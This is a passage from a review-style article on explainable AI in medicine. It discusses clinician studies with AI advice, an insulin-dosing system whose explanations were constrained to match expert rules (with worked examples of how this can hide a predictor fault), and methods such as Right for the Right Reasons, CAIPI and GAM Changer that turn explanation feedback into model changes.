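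The researchers wrote all the recommendations, which were safe for four patients and unsafe for two. The unsafe doses were extreme, such as a sharp increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes cases in which the doctor asked for senior help. The paper's abstract compares this 92% with the 29%, but the 29% does not include requests for help, so it is fairer to compare it with the 83%.

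These doctors did much better than the clinicians who saw the biased models. But an extreme dose is easier to recognise as wrong than a plausible diagnosis, and the doctors had already committed to their own doses. They also knew that nobody had yet tested the tool prospectively. Every doctor saw the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped. Doctors who rejected a recommendation may also still have been influenced by it. The fraction of the way that doctors moved from their own dose towards the AI's did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations.

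A doctor's final decision doesn't reveal whether she went back to check the evidence, as *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) notes about X-ray reading. The doctors in the simulated ward wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. In a separate paper on these data, Nagendran and colleagues counted fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 704 times when the advice was safe and 962 times when it was unsafe. Almost all of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. Average fixations on the explanations rose from 75 to 94, but this difference could be due to chance, and a calculation after the experiment suggested that the sample was too small to tell.

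Festor and colleagues report that the doctors in their study did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice. The doctors probably compared the dose with the impression they had already formed of the patient. That is a sensible way to catch an extreme dose, but it would not work as well for an error that fitted that impression.

One of the four explanations listed the five most important features. For its size on the screen, this list attracted the least attention. The examples from the AI's training data attracted the most, but doctors rated them the least useful, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations overall. Across all four types, attention was unrelated to rated usefulness.

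### Negotiating with advice and confirming a first view

Clinicians sometimes accept only part of a recommendation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive-care clinicians make sepsis decisions with an AI system that explained its recommendations. The explanations generally raised their confidence in the AI. Some clinicians ignored the advice and some trusted it, but clinicians often followed one part and rejected or postponed another, which the researchers called negotiation. For example, a doctor might accept a suggested vasopressor dose but wait an hour before giving more fluid. An experiment that records only agreement would miss both this partial acceptance and what the doctor objected to.

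Explanations may also strengthen a view the clinician already holds. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues tested this with 23 health professionals in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*. Participants decided whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients with both cancer and COVID-19. For the first five, they saw a real model's recommendation and severity score. For the other five, they also saw SHAP bars and a plot showing where the patient fell among earlier patients.

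| Median time per decision | Clinician agreed with the model | Clinician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and score | 48 seconds | 61 seconds |
| With explanation | 38 seconds | 84 seconds |

Decisions that matched the recommendation were faster with an explanation (p = 0.04). The paper interprets this as a risk of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. An explanation that agreed with participants may have reassured them, so they moved on. They seem to have thought for longer when it did not agree, which would be a benefit, but the increase from 61 to 84 seconds could be due to chance (p = 0.17).

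Practice is another plausible reason for the faster decisions, because the explained cases always came last. Nine of the 23 participants also hurried, finishing the whole questionnaire in under 15 minutes. The times are therefore consistent with confirmation bias but are not strong evidence for it.

The model wrongly recommended discharge for one patient in each set. Fifteen of the 23 professionals followed the wrong advice when it came without an explanation, and 11 did when it came with one. The two patients had different illnesses, so the explanation may have helped, or one error may have been easier to spot.

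Both errors also show a limit of importance scores, which is that SHAP scores only the inputs a model has. The model estimated the severity of COVID-19 and took no account of cancer emergencies. Three days after chemotherapy, one patient had kidney trouble and tumour lysis syndrome, in which dying cancer cells release harmful amounts of their contents into the blood. Every bar on the screen could look reasonable even though the decisive fact had no bar. A clinician who looks only for unreasonable scores will miss this kind of error. Most participants (57%) said that the explanation did not change their understanding of when and why the model went wrong.

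### Comparing rival diagnoses

An ordinary explanation gives reasons for the AI's answer, so the reader has to think of the alternatives herself. A contrasting explanation shows why the model ranked one diagnosis above another. With SHAP, this only requires subtracting one diagnosis's scores from the other's, provided both sets use the same comparison group. Suppose a biased model gives an 85-year-old's age a score of +0.40 for pneumonia and +0.03 for heart failure, and gives fever +0.05 for pneumonia and 0 for heart failure. The contrast is +0.37 for age and +0.05 for fever. The clinician can then see that the model ranks pneumonia higher almost entirely because the patient is old. This is a poor reason, since heart failure is also common at 85, and she might well have missed the problem if she had seen only the scores for pneumonia.

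There is little evidence on how well this works in medicine. The imaging review by Ud Din and colleagues links better decisions more clearly to explanations based on examples or on medical concepts, such as a named sign of disease, than to importance scores. It includes the favourable study of arguments for and against a diagnosis. The review compares studies with different tasks and readers, so the type of explanation may not be the cause.

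In a test outside medicine, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge whether reviews were positive or negative with an AI's help. Highlighting the words that supported both possible answers did not make people significantly more accurate than showing the AI's confidence alone. Clinicians may find this contrast more useful, because they know which findings separate two diseases.

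### Making people stop and think

Designers can also add a step that slows users down before they accept the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps in *To Trust or to Think*, with members of the public who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Participants had to decide before they saw the AI's answer, wait for it, or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who saw ordinary explanations, but they still followed it too often, and they liked these designs least. The steps mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

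A hospital can't assume the same benefit for its clinicians. In the dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, answering before or after seeing the AI made hardly any difference to final accuracy. Friction also takes time on every case, including the large majority in which the AI is right, and clinicians who dislike a step will look for ways around it. Friction might be more worthwhile if it appeared only when the AI and the clinician disagreed or the model's output was close to its decision threshold.

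### Showing similar images with confirmed labels

In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tested a display that lets clinicians check the AI's diagnosis against other images. It shows the patient's X-ray beside four others in which physicians have confirmed the diagnosis that the AI proposed. The clinician compares the images and decides whether they match. The display doesn't explain how the model reached its answer.

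Sixty-nine physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 X-rays from a list of 14 options. They had no AI for three X-rays, the AI's diagnosis alone for three, its diagnosis with an optional heat map for three, and its diagnosis with the four confirmed images for three. The AI was right on two thirds of the X-rays.

| Correct diagnoses | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
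| AI diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| With heat map | 65% | 25% |
| With confirmed images | 69% | 27% |

When the AI was right, physicians were most accurate with the confirmed images, but their lead of 5 points over the diagnosis alone is small compared with each figure's margin of error of about 12 points. When the AI was wrong, no display noticeably changed accuracy. Even the wrong diagnosis alone did not noticeably lower it, probably because physicians got only 24% of those X-rays right unaided, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

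This is a weak test of whether confirmed images help physicians notice the AI's errors. Each physician saw on average only one wrong diagnosis with each display. The images also illustrated only the AI's own diagnosis, so a physician given a wrong diagnosis saw four examples of the wrong disease and none of the right one. A natural next experiment would add examples of the next most likely disease so that physicians could compare the two.

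### Withholding doubtful predictions

All these designs still rely on the clinician to notice the error. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) followed up the 2023 experiment by testing a system that hides predictions likely to be wrong (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*). They gave 259 clinicians nine cases of respiratory failure, again with three possible causes. The first three cases had no AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all the predictions, while 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the doubtful ones.

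The results below cover the diagnoses the system marked as doubtful. Clinicians chose a treatment for each condition, such as antibiotics for pneumonia.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 12 points, close to the 11-point drop in the earlier experiment. Withholding them returned unneeded treatments to their usual level, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than usual. Missing a needed treatment may be the worse error in respiratory failure, since delaying antibiotics can be dangerous.

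Clinicians seem to have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the predictions still on the screen made those diseases come to mind more easily. Either effect would be a problem for any system that gives advice on only some of a patient's conditions.

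The test also favoured the system, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, and would let some errors through. Low confidence would be unlikely to reveal a shortcut, since a model that reacts to age may be very confident about every patient over 80.

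Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before did better when the AI withheld its predictions. Their accuracy returned to its level without AI, and they missed only 2 percentage points more of the needed treatments, compared with 13 points more among clinicians without that experience. Practice with AI may explain the difference, but the experienced group also included more physicians and more older clinicians, and the researchers did not design the experiment to compare these groups.

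## Correcting the explanation but not the prediction: an insulin-dosing system

In the experiments so far, a clinician who disliked an explanation could do little except reject the advice. A project at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai uses an AI system to suggest insulin doses for inpatients with type 2 diabetes. When doctors objected to this system's importance scores, engineers changed how the software calculated them. Haowei He, Zhen Ying and colleagues describe the process in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (February 2026), and they also tested the new explanations on clinicians.

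### The dose predictor

The neural network that predicts the doses builds on an earlier system, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed with the records of 12,981 inpatients and described in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*. The earlier system divides each day into seven periods, from before breakfast to bedtime, and uses the patient's glucose readings, past insulin doses, other drugs and laboratory results. One part forecasts how the patient's glucose will respond to a dose. Another part chooses the dose, which it learned to do partly by copying doctors and partly by using the forecasts to try out doses.

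Wang and colleagues compared the system's doses with those of an expert panel for 40 patients. The system's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units of insulin on average, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians and 0.95 for senior ones. In a five-day trial with 16 patients, average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, but the trial had no comparison group, and patients in hospital for poorly controlled diabetes would probably have improved anyway.

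He and colleagues report that their own predictor had an average error of 0.997 units for patients at Zhongshan and 1.116 units for patients at two other Shanghai hospitals.

### Scores for pairs of inputs

The right insulin dose often depends on a combination of two facts. For example, high glucose after lunch suggests something different if the patient had a full dose beforehand than if a doctor had just cut the dose. An ordinary SHAP display hides such joint effects, as it did with lactate and age.

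He and colleagues therefore chose the Shapley-Taylor index, which scores pairs of inputs as well as single ones. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, define the score of a single input as the change in the output when that input alone is known. The score of a pair, *i* and *j*, is

$$I_{ij}=\frac{2}{M}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)}{\binom{M-1}{|T|}}$$

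As before, *N* is the set of all *M* inputs, and *v* is the model's output when only some of them are known. The numerator is the joint effect of the two inputs minus their separate effects. The formula averages this difference over the possible orders of the inputs, where *T* is the set of inputs that come before both.

In the earlier example, the estimated risk of death was 0.10 with neither input known, 0.30 with only lactate, 0.15 with only age and 0.45 with both. Lactate now scores 0.20, age scores 0.05, and the pair scores 0.45 − 0.30 − 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.10. The three scores add up to 0.35, the difference between 0.10 and 0.45. The doctor can now see the interaction, which SHAP had split between its scores of 0.25 for lactate and 0.10 for age.

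He and colleagues chose this index partly because its scores always add up in this way, whereas scores from an older method, the Shapley interaction index, may not. However, the formula in their article is the one that Dhamdhere and colleagues give for the older method. In the example, it produces 0.25, 0.10 and 0.10, which add up to 0.45 instead of 0.35. This may be only a mistake in the write-up, because the software estimates the scores without using the formula directly.

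As with SHAP, there are usually too many combinations of inputs to calculate the scores exactly. Like LIME, the software runs the predictor on many copies of the patient's record, each with some inputs replaced. It then uses LASSO, a form of regression that favours small coefficients, to find the scores that best reproduce the predictor's doses.

### From objections to penalties

Three specialists reviewed the explanations. For each feature, they judged whether it should affect the dose, whether it pushed the dose in the right direction, and whether its effect was about the right size. They discussed their objections with the engineers, who encoded them as penalties in the regression. The two groups repeated this process until the specialists agreed that the explanations made medical sense.

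In outline, the software looks for the scores that minimise

$$\sum_{m}w_m\bigl(\langle\alpha,x_m\rangle-y_m\bigr)^2+\sum_k\lambda_k\,\text{Constraint}_k(\alpha)$$

Here *α* is the list of scores, *x<sub>m</sub>* records which inputs remain in altered copy *m*, *y<sub>m</sub>* is the predictor's dose for that copy, and *w<sub>m</sub>* is the copy's weight. The first sum measures how badly the scores reproduce the predictor's doses. The second adds a penalty for scores that break a medical rule, and each *λ<sub>k</sub>* controls how much one kind of rule counts.

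The rules fall into five groups:

- **Glucose changes:** a rise in glucose should not count as a reason for less insulin, or a fall as a reason for more.
- **Other diabetes drugs:** the scores for changes in these drugs should fit their known effect on the need for insulin.
- **Relevant readings:** the explanation should concentrate on glucose readings from the time when the insulin in question is active.
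- **Missing records:** gaps in the record should not receive too much weight.
- **Glucose and insulin together:** the score for a glucose reading paired with an earlier dose should make medical sense.

In one example, a patient's lunchtime dose had gone down from 6 units to 3 the day before. Glucose after lunch had then risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L, which suggests that 3 units was too little. But the original explanation gave the combination a negative score, as if it were a reason for a lower dose. After the engineers added the penalty, the score was positive.

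### Agreement with experts

Three endocrinologists compared the original and final explanations for 40 cases without knowing which was which. They named the three features that should matter most for each dose and also marked the individual items in the explanations. The ten highest-ranked items included 58.6% of the named features in the original explanations and 80.6% in the final ones.

| Items that the experts judged to have | Original | Final |
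|---|---|---|
| A relevant feature | 89.8% | 95.0% |
| A relevant feature and the right direction | 63.3% | 79.8% |
| A relevant feature and the right direction and size | 52.5% | 74.3% |

The share of all items that had a relevant feature but the wrong direction fell from 26.5% in the original version to 15.2% in the final version.

These figures measure plausibility. The experts marked the explanations against medical guidelines, and the penalties had pushed the scores towards medical guidelines, so some improvement was almost certain. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) explains that such marks cannot test faithfulness because the knowledge experts compare an explanation with is independent of the model. A textbook list of reasons for raising insulin might have received good marks here without anyone running the predictor.

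### Clinicians' doses, with sound and shuffled explanations

Eight clinicians then set doses for the same 40 patients three times, at least a week apart: first without AI, then with the AI's dose, and then with both the AI's dose and the final version of the explanation. The researchers measured error as the difference between the clinician's dose and an expert panel's dose.

| | Average dose error (units) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
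|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI dose with explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The average error fell by 0.13 units when clinicians saw the dose and by another 0.12 when they also saw the explanation. The total fall, from 1.14 to 0.89, was statistically significant, but neither step was significant on its own. He and colleagues observe that the dose alone contributed little and suggest that explanations may be indispensable in some settings, but their averages don't support giving the explanation more credit than the dose. The explained cases also came last, when clinicians were seeing the same patients for the third time, so practice may account for part of the second fall.

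Accuracy improved significantly among the four junior clinicians but hardly changed among the four senior ones, while both groups became more confident. No clinician used the original explanations, so the experiment can't show that the specialists' corrections made the explanations more useful. According to Syfrah's copy of the registry entry, the researchers registered the study in May 2024, eleven months after it ended, so the registration doesn't show that they chose the outcomes before seeing the data.

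In a further test with ten cases, He and colleagues kept the AI's doses but shuffled the explanations, so that features appeared beside other features' contributions. Experts checked that none of the resulting items was medically plausible, and nobody told the clinicians about the change. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior doctors.

This suggests that the junior doctors read the explanations and responded to their content, whereas the Vienna physicians had followed advice about equally closely with and without a random graphic. But He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence, so a doctor who became less sure of her dose after seeing a nonsensical explanation would lose points, even though doubt was a reasonable response.

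The test also covers only one of two possible dangers. It left the AI's doses unchanged and shuffled the explanations, which gave clinicians bad reasons to doubt or change the doses. It did not cover bad doses with plausible explanations, which could also do harm by removing a good reason for doubt. The constraints could produce that combination.

### What the constraints leave unchanged

The published method changes only the explanation. Its regression can adjust the scores but not the predictor's doses, which are fixed targets. The article does not describe retraining the predictor after the experts' feedback or compare the predictor's accuracy before and after. Some of its wording suggests that the predictor also changes, as when it credits the method with "improving algorithmic predictions in line with clinical knowledge". A later review, *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*,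 could give the same impression because it discusses the work as an example of building explainability "directly into insulin-management models".

In the lunchtime case, the negative score may have been an error in the explanation, or it may have correctly shown that the predictor lowered the dose when it should have raised it. Either way, the penalty made the score positive, and the recommended dose stayed the same.

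An invented example shows how this can hide a fault. Suppose a predictor starts from 8 units for an average patient and has two inputs, yesterday's dose and this morning's glucose. For this patient, both are above average. Yesterday's dose raises the estimate by 4 units. The high glucose should raise it too, but the predictor has wrongly learned to lower the estimate when glucose is high, so it subtracts 1 unit and recommends 11. A faithful explanation shows +4 for yesterday's dose and −1 for glucose, and any diabetes specialist would object to the −1.

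Suppose the specialists say that this glucose reading ought to add about 1 unit, and the engineers add the penalty 3(*g* − 1)², where *g* is the score for glucose. To keep the example simple, leave out the pair score and require the other two to add up to the 3 units between 8 and 11. Yesterday's dose then scores 3 − *g*. The altered copies that keep only one input each have a weight of one half, so the software minimises

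$$\tfrac12(g+1)^2+\tfrac12\bigl((3-g)-4\bigr)^2+3(g-1)^2=(g+1)^2+3(g-1)^2$$

The minimum is at *g* = 0.5.

| | Faithful scores | Scores with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's dose | +4 | +2.5 |
| High glucose | −1 | +0.5 |
| Recommended dose (units) | 11 | 11 |

The new explanation looks sensible and adds up to the recommended dose, but the predictor still recommends less insulin for patients with higher glucose. If the glucose reading had been low, the same fault could have added insulin for a patient already at risk of dangerously low blood sugar. If the engineers enforced the specialists' view more strongly, with a weight of 9 instead of 3, the glucose score would be +0.8 and the fault would be even harder to see.

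The previous section gave four reasons why a score can look wrong, and only one of them was a faulty explanation method. A penalty treats all four the same way and can even suppress a sensible pattern. For example, doctors might reduce insulin after a high reading if they knew the patient had just eaten sugar to treat a low one, and a predictor trained on their decisions might learn to do the same.

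### The case for constraining explanations

He and colleagues argue that purely computational scores can contradict established medical knowledge and may confuse or mislead the clinicians who see them. Their results with shuffled explanations support this concern, at least for junior doctors. If the doses are usually good, a doctor who rejects one because of an odd score will usually make a worse decision. They also took the rules from guidelines rather than from the specialists' personal experience.

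*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) puts even less emphasis on faithfulness. It argues for explanations that draw on domain knowledge and familiar patterns of reasoning, even if they follow the algorithm less exactly. Users in that study wanted explanations tied to the care they were giving and showed no interest in how the algorithm worked. But the explanation they find clearest may hide a fault in the algorithm.

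A better argument for the constraints is statistical. The software estimates many scores from a limited sample of altered copies, so some will have the wrong sign by chance. It can also divide the credit between related inputs, such as two glucose readings a few hours apart, in several ways that reproduce the predictor's doses almost equally well. Medical rules will tend to correct the wrong signs and select the clearest of these explanations if the predictor has learned sound medicine, but that is one of the things a doctor would use the explanation to check.

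Some ways of adding medical knowledge avoid this problem. *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations* (Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues, 2022) presents a general method that, like the insulin system, balances the quality of an explanation against its fit with the user's knowledge. The paper applies the method to counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would change the model's prediction. For a patient at risk of diabetes, the method might produce "run 30 minutes longer and lose 2 kg" rather than an explanation in terms of blood sugar and carbohydrate. Favouring familiar features may make the suggested change larger than necessary, but the explanation remains true of the model because the method accepts only changes that alter the prediction. Penalties on importance scores have no such requirement, so they can produce false explanations.

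Hiding a fault from clinicians might do less harm than one would expect, because many of them miss faults even when an explanation shows them. In the experiment by Jabbour and her colleagues, heat maps that highlighted patients' bones barely helped clinicians resist a biased model. The specialists and engineers in Shanghai were much better placed to investigate a fault, since they had time to study odd scores and could rerun the predictor, so a −1 beside high glucose would have been a useful lead for them.

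### Checks that would settle the question

He and colleagues made one check on the predictor itself, permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model performs when the values of one input are shuffled among patients. Past insulin doses were influential, broadly in line with their scores, which gives some support to the overall ranking. But permutation importance does not show whether a higher input raises or lowers the prediction, so it could not have revealed that a predictor used glucose in the wrong direction.

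Two other explanation methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, also ranked past insulin doses highly and gave glucose little importance for some types of insulin. The researchers took this as a sign that these methods needed improvement. But the predictor may in fact depend more on past doses than on glucose, as a system that learned partly by copying doctors might. Their rule on relevant readings raised the proportion of such readings in the explanations from 30.9% to 65.4% at Zhongshan, and from 26.0% to 43.5% at the other hospitals. Without a test of faithfulness, we cannot tell whether the explanations became more accurate or only put more emphasis on glucose.

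The simplest test would be to report how well the scores reproduce the predictor's doses with and without the penalties, using altered copies not used in the fitting. The software already calculates this kind of error when it fits the scores. In the invented example, the predictor gives 7 units from the glucose reading alone and 12 from yesterday's dose alone. The faithful scores reproduce both figures exactly, while the penalised ones imply 8.5 and 10.5, an error of 1.5 units each time. If the penalties in the real system hardly increased the error, that would be good evidence that they had selected among equally faithful explanations. The article reports the experts' marks but not this comparison.

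An average could hide a few serious cases, so the researchers should separately test the scores whose direction the penalties had reversed. For the lunchtime patient, they could run the predictor with the real values of the earlier dose and glucose reading, with each replaced in turn, and with both replaced. The four recommended doses would show whether the combination raised or lowered the recommendation. Even a faithful score could occasionally disagree with this result, because it averages over other combinations of inputs, but frequent disagreement would be a clear warning that the scores were unfaithful.

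The most convincing test would use a predictor with a known fault. Researchers could train one to lower the dose when glucose rises, then see whether the constrained explanations still revealed the fault. They could also show clinicians its doses with constrained or unconstrained explanations and count how many bad doses the clinicians caught with each. If a check traced an odd score to the predictor, the experts' rule would belong in the predictor, where *Knowledge-constrained neural additive modeling for hypoglycemia risk stratification in older adults* (2026) puts its medical constraints.

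## Algorithms that turn feedback on explanations into a changed model

The penalties in the insulin system adjusted the scores but did not change the predictor. A similar penalty, applied while the predictor trains, can make it stop using an input that clinicians object to. Engineers can also turn an objection into new training cases, edit the model by hand, or use the objection to choose between models. All these methods start from explanation feedback, which is a clinician's statement that an importance score is wrong in its feature, direction or size. Most can use only part of that statement.

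### Penalising the use of an input

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters to minimize a number called the loss. Normally the loss measures only how far the predictions are from the correct answers, so a network that bases its predictions on a scanner mark can have as low a loss as one that bases them on the lung. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) added a term to the loss that penalizes reliance on irrelevant features such as the scanner mark.

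An expert fills in a table, *A*, with a row for each patient and a column for each input. She enters 1 where an input should be irrelevant to that patient's prediction and 0 everywhere else. The loss is then

$$L=\underbrace{-\sum_n\sum_k y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}}+\underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_n\sum_d\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2}_{\text{right reasons}}+\underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2}_{\text{small parameters}}$$

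In the first term, *y<sub>nk</sub>* is 1 if patient *n* has diagnosis *k* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ<sub>nk</sub>* is the model's predicted probability of that diagnosis. The term is large when the model gives the right diagnosis a low probability. The derivative in the second term measures how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to a small change in input *d*. Multiplying it by *A<sub>nd</sub>* removes every input the expert did not mark, and squaring it makes increases and decreases count equally. The third term keeps the model's parameters, *θ*, small, a standard precaution against fitting noise. Training on this loss produces a new model whose predictions respond less to the marked inputs.

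The weight *λ*₁ sets how much the reasons count relative to the answers. Engineers usually choose it by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best accuracy on held-out data. That can fail here because the held-out data normally contain the same shortcut, so the chosen value may leave the shortcut in place. Ross and colleagues recommend raising *λ*₁ until the first two terms are about equal in size. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a much larger weight the model did no better than guessing.

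They tried the method on images of handwritten digits with a grey square added to one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network recognised 55% of the test digits, compared with 96% for the same kind of network on ordinary images. With the penalty and every square marked as irrelevant, it matched the network on ordinary images. The feedback came from the researchers rather than users, and they knew exactly what to mark because they had planted the squares.

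The expert may not have to mark every case. In another test, a network could classify small coloured images by either of two rules. Marking about 5% of the images was enough to switch the network from one rule to the other, and marking 50 images (0.2%) was enough if every training step included some of them.

The method lets a doctor object that an input should not matter, but not that an input such as age counts for too little. Ross and colleagues considered rewarding the model for responding strongly to relevant inputs but decided against it, because a good model may respond very little to a relevant input when its prediction is already confident.

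The derivative also differs from the score that a clinician sees. Suppose a model's estimate jumps by 0.25 as lactate passes 2 and is flat on either side. A patient with a lactate of 5 may get a large SHAP score, because SHAP compares 5 with other patients' values. But the derivative at 5 is zero, so this patient adds nothing to the penalty.

The penalty has another gap when the model chooses between only two diagnoses. The sum of the logarithms is then log *p* + log(1 − *p*), which is flat at *p* = 0.5, so the penalty vanishes for patients for whom the model rates both diagnoses equally likely. A shortcut can most easily change the prediction for these patients. Ross and colleagues also tried a version that uses only the probability of the predicted diagnosis, which avoids this problem and worked about as well.

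### Adding altered copies of a case

CAIPI, a method from *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018), leaves the loss as it is and changes the training data. It works in rounds:

1. The program picks a case that would be informative to label, often one the model is unsure about. It shows the user the prediction and a LIME explanation.
2. If the prediction is wrong, the user corrects it. If the prediction is right but the explanation relies on something irrelevant, the user marks the irrelevant part.
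3. The program makes copies of the case in which the marked part has different values, such as random ones or ones from another case with the same label. The copies keep the original label.
4. The program adds the case and its copies to the training data and trains the model again.

If a radiologist marks the scanner's stamp on a pneumonia X-ray as irrelevant, the algorithm adds copies to the training data that show the same lungs with different stamps, all still labelled as pneumonia. The stamp then predicts the diagnosis less well, so the model is less likely to rely on it. The method changes only the data, so it works with any kind of model. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) describes correct predictions with wrong explanations as the main target of this kind of learning.

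Teso and Kersting tested the altered copies on 70,000 pictures of clothing with the same kind of planted squares. With one altered copy of each training picture, accuracy on the test pictures rose from 48% to 82%. With more copies, it exceeded the 85% achieved with the gradient penalty. The researchers simulated the corrections, which were always right and complete. In another test, a model that tends to spread its weight over many inputs hardly responded to corrections, so the method's success depends partly on the model.

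The results on medical images were much less impressive. Slany, Ott and colleagues (2022), in *CAIPI in Practice*, trained a small network to tell chest CT scans from abdominal ones. They started with 100 labelled scans and added another 100, one per round. Their copies contained only the relevant part of the scan, which the program resized, rotated and moved.

| Altered copies per correction | Best accuracy | Best overlap between explanation and correct region |
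|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 41.6% |
| 1 | 95.4% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 94.5% | 40.4% |
| 5 | 96.8% | 42.9% |

Neither column shows a trend. A second version, which also used corrected explanations for wrong predictions, reached 97.5% accuracy with one copy (the figure in the paper's abstract) and 96.8% without copies. Slany and colleagues conclude that the corrections improved neither the predictions nor the explanations. The method needed far fewer labelled scans than ordinary training, but so did the version without copies.

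This does not show that CAIPI fails on medical images, because nobody had planted a shortcut in these scans and a chest is easy to tell from an abdomen, so there was little to correct. The overlap measure is also harsh, because it gives a score of zero to maps that highlight everything except the correct region. Slany and colleagues often saw such maps, which a person would understand.

The copies are useful only if the original label still applies to them. If a radiologist's mark accidentally covers part of the pneumonia, the program will generate images without that part and train the model to treat them as showing the whole disease.

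### Using the size of a correction

CAIPI treats a marked input as having no effect. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions*, let the expert replace a score with any other number. Their simpler version uses occlusion scores. An input's occlusion score is the change in the model's output when the patient's own value replaces a reference value, such as the average. If the correct output for the patient is *y* and the expert says that input *i* should score *R*, then

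$$f(x\text{ with the reference value for input }i)=y-R$$

The program adds this altered patient to the training data with *y* − *R* as the target, and trains the model again.

In the invented case, the model estimated the man's risk of death at 0.45 with both lactate and age known and at 0.30 with lactate alone, so his age has an occlusion score of 0.15. Its SHAP score was 0.10, because SHAP averages over both orders of adding the two features. Suppose the doctor accepts the 0.45 but thinks age should account for 0.25 of it. The program then adds a patient with the same lactate, an average age and a target of 0.20 (0.45 minus 0.25).

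Her correction therefore implies that a different patient, one of average age with this lactate, has a 20% risk of dying, where the model predicts 30%. She may never have thought about such a patient, and might give a better answer if someone asked her about one directly.

Michiels and colleagues show that, for a linear model, one fully corrected explanation is enough to set every weight correctly. They also show that CAIPI can make a model worse. In a simulation with five inputs, they told CAIPI to treat the least important input as irrelevant, and the model's error grew because that input had a small but real effect. When they supplied the correct small importance score instead, the error fell quickly towards zero. The comparison is a little unfair to CAIPI, which was designed for truly irrelevant inputs, but clinicians could easily make the same mistake by marking an input as irrelevant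 when they mean that it should matter only a little.

The version using SHAP scores did worse than the one using occlusion. A set of SHAP scores does not determine what the model should output for every combination of inputs, so the researchers assumed that each input adds the same amount in every combination, which rules out interactions. In the invented case, lactate added 0.20 when it came first and 0.30 when it came after age, and this version would train the model to add the same amount both times.

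Another difficulty is that hospital records show whether a patient died, not what the risk was. Most classifiers need training cases labelled 0 or 1. With these classifiers, a correction can specify only whether replacing an input changes the label, and the doctor's value of 0.25 cannot be used as one.

Michiels and colleagues simulated almost all their corrections by taking them from a model that they treated as correct. The exception was a test on *Titanic* passengers, in which they turned the rule "women and children first" into corrected scores, which improved predictions of who survived. Rough human knowledge can therefore be enough to improve predictions, at least when it is as simple and reliable as this rule. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that correcting scores might take an expert longer than labelling more cases.

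### Removing a feature or editing its curve

The simplest response to an objectionable feature is to delete it and retrain the model. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, interviewed seven data scientists, most of whom already reworked their features to remove odd patterns. One removed features when domain experts thought the model used them wrongly. But deleting a feature also removes the medically sound information it carries.

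An additive model allows smaller changes. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as death from pneumonia, it has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=c+h_1(\text{age})+h_2(\text{temperature})+\dots$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability and *c* is a constant. Each feature has its own curve, *h*, which gives its contribution at every value. The model adds up the contributions and converts the sum into a probability. The curves are both the explanation and the model, so editing a curve also changes the predictions, whereas the specialists' corrections to the insulin system's explanations did not.

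Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a program for editing these curves on screen. The user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, smooth it, or make it only rise or only fall. The program immediately shows how the edit changes accuracy and which patients it affects, and it keeps a record of edits so that the user can undo any of them.

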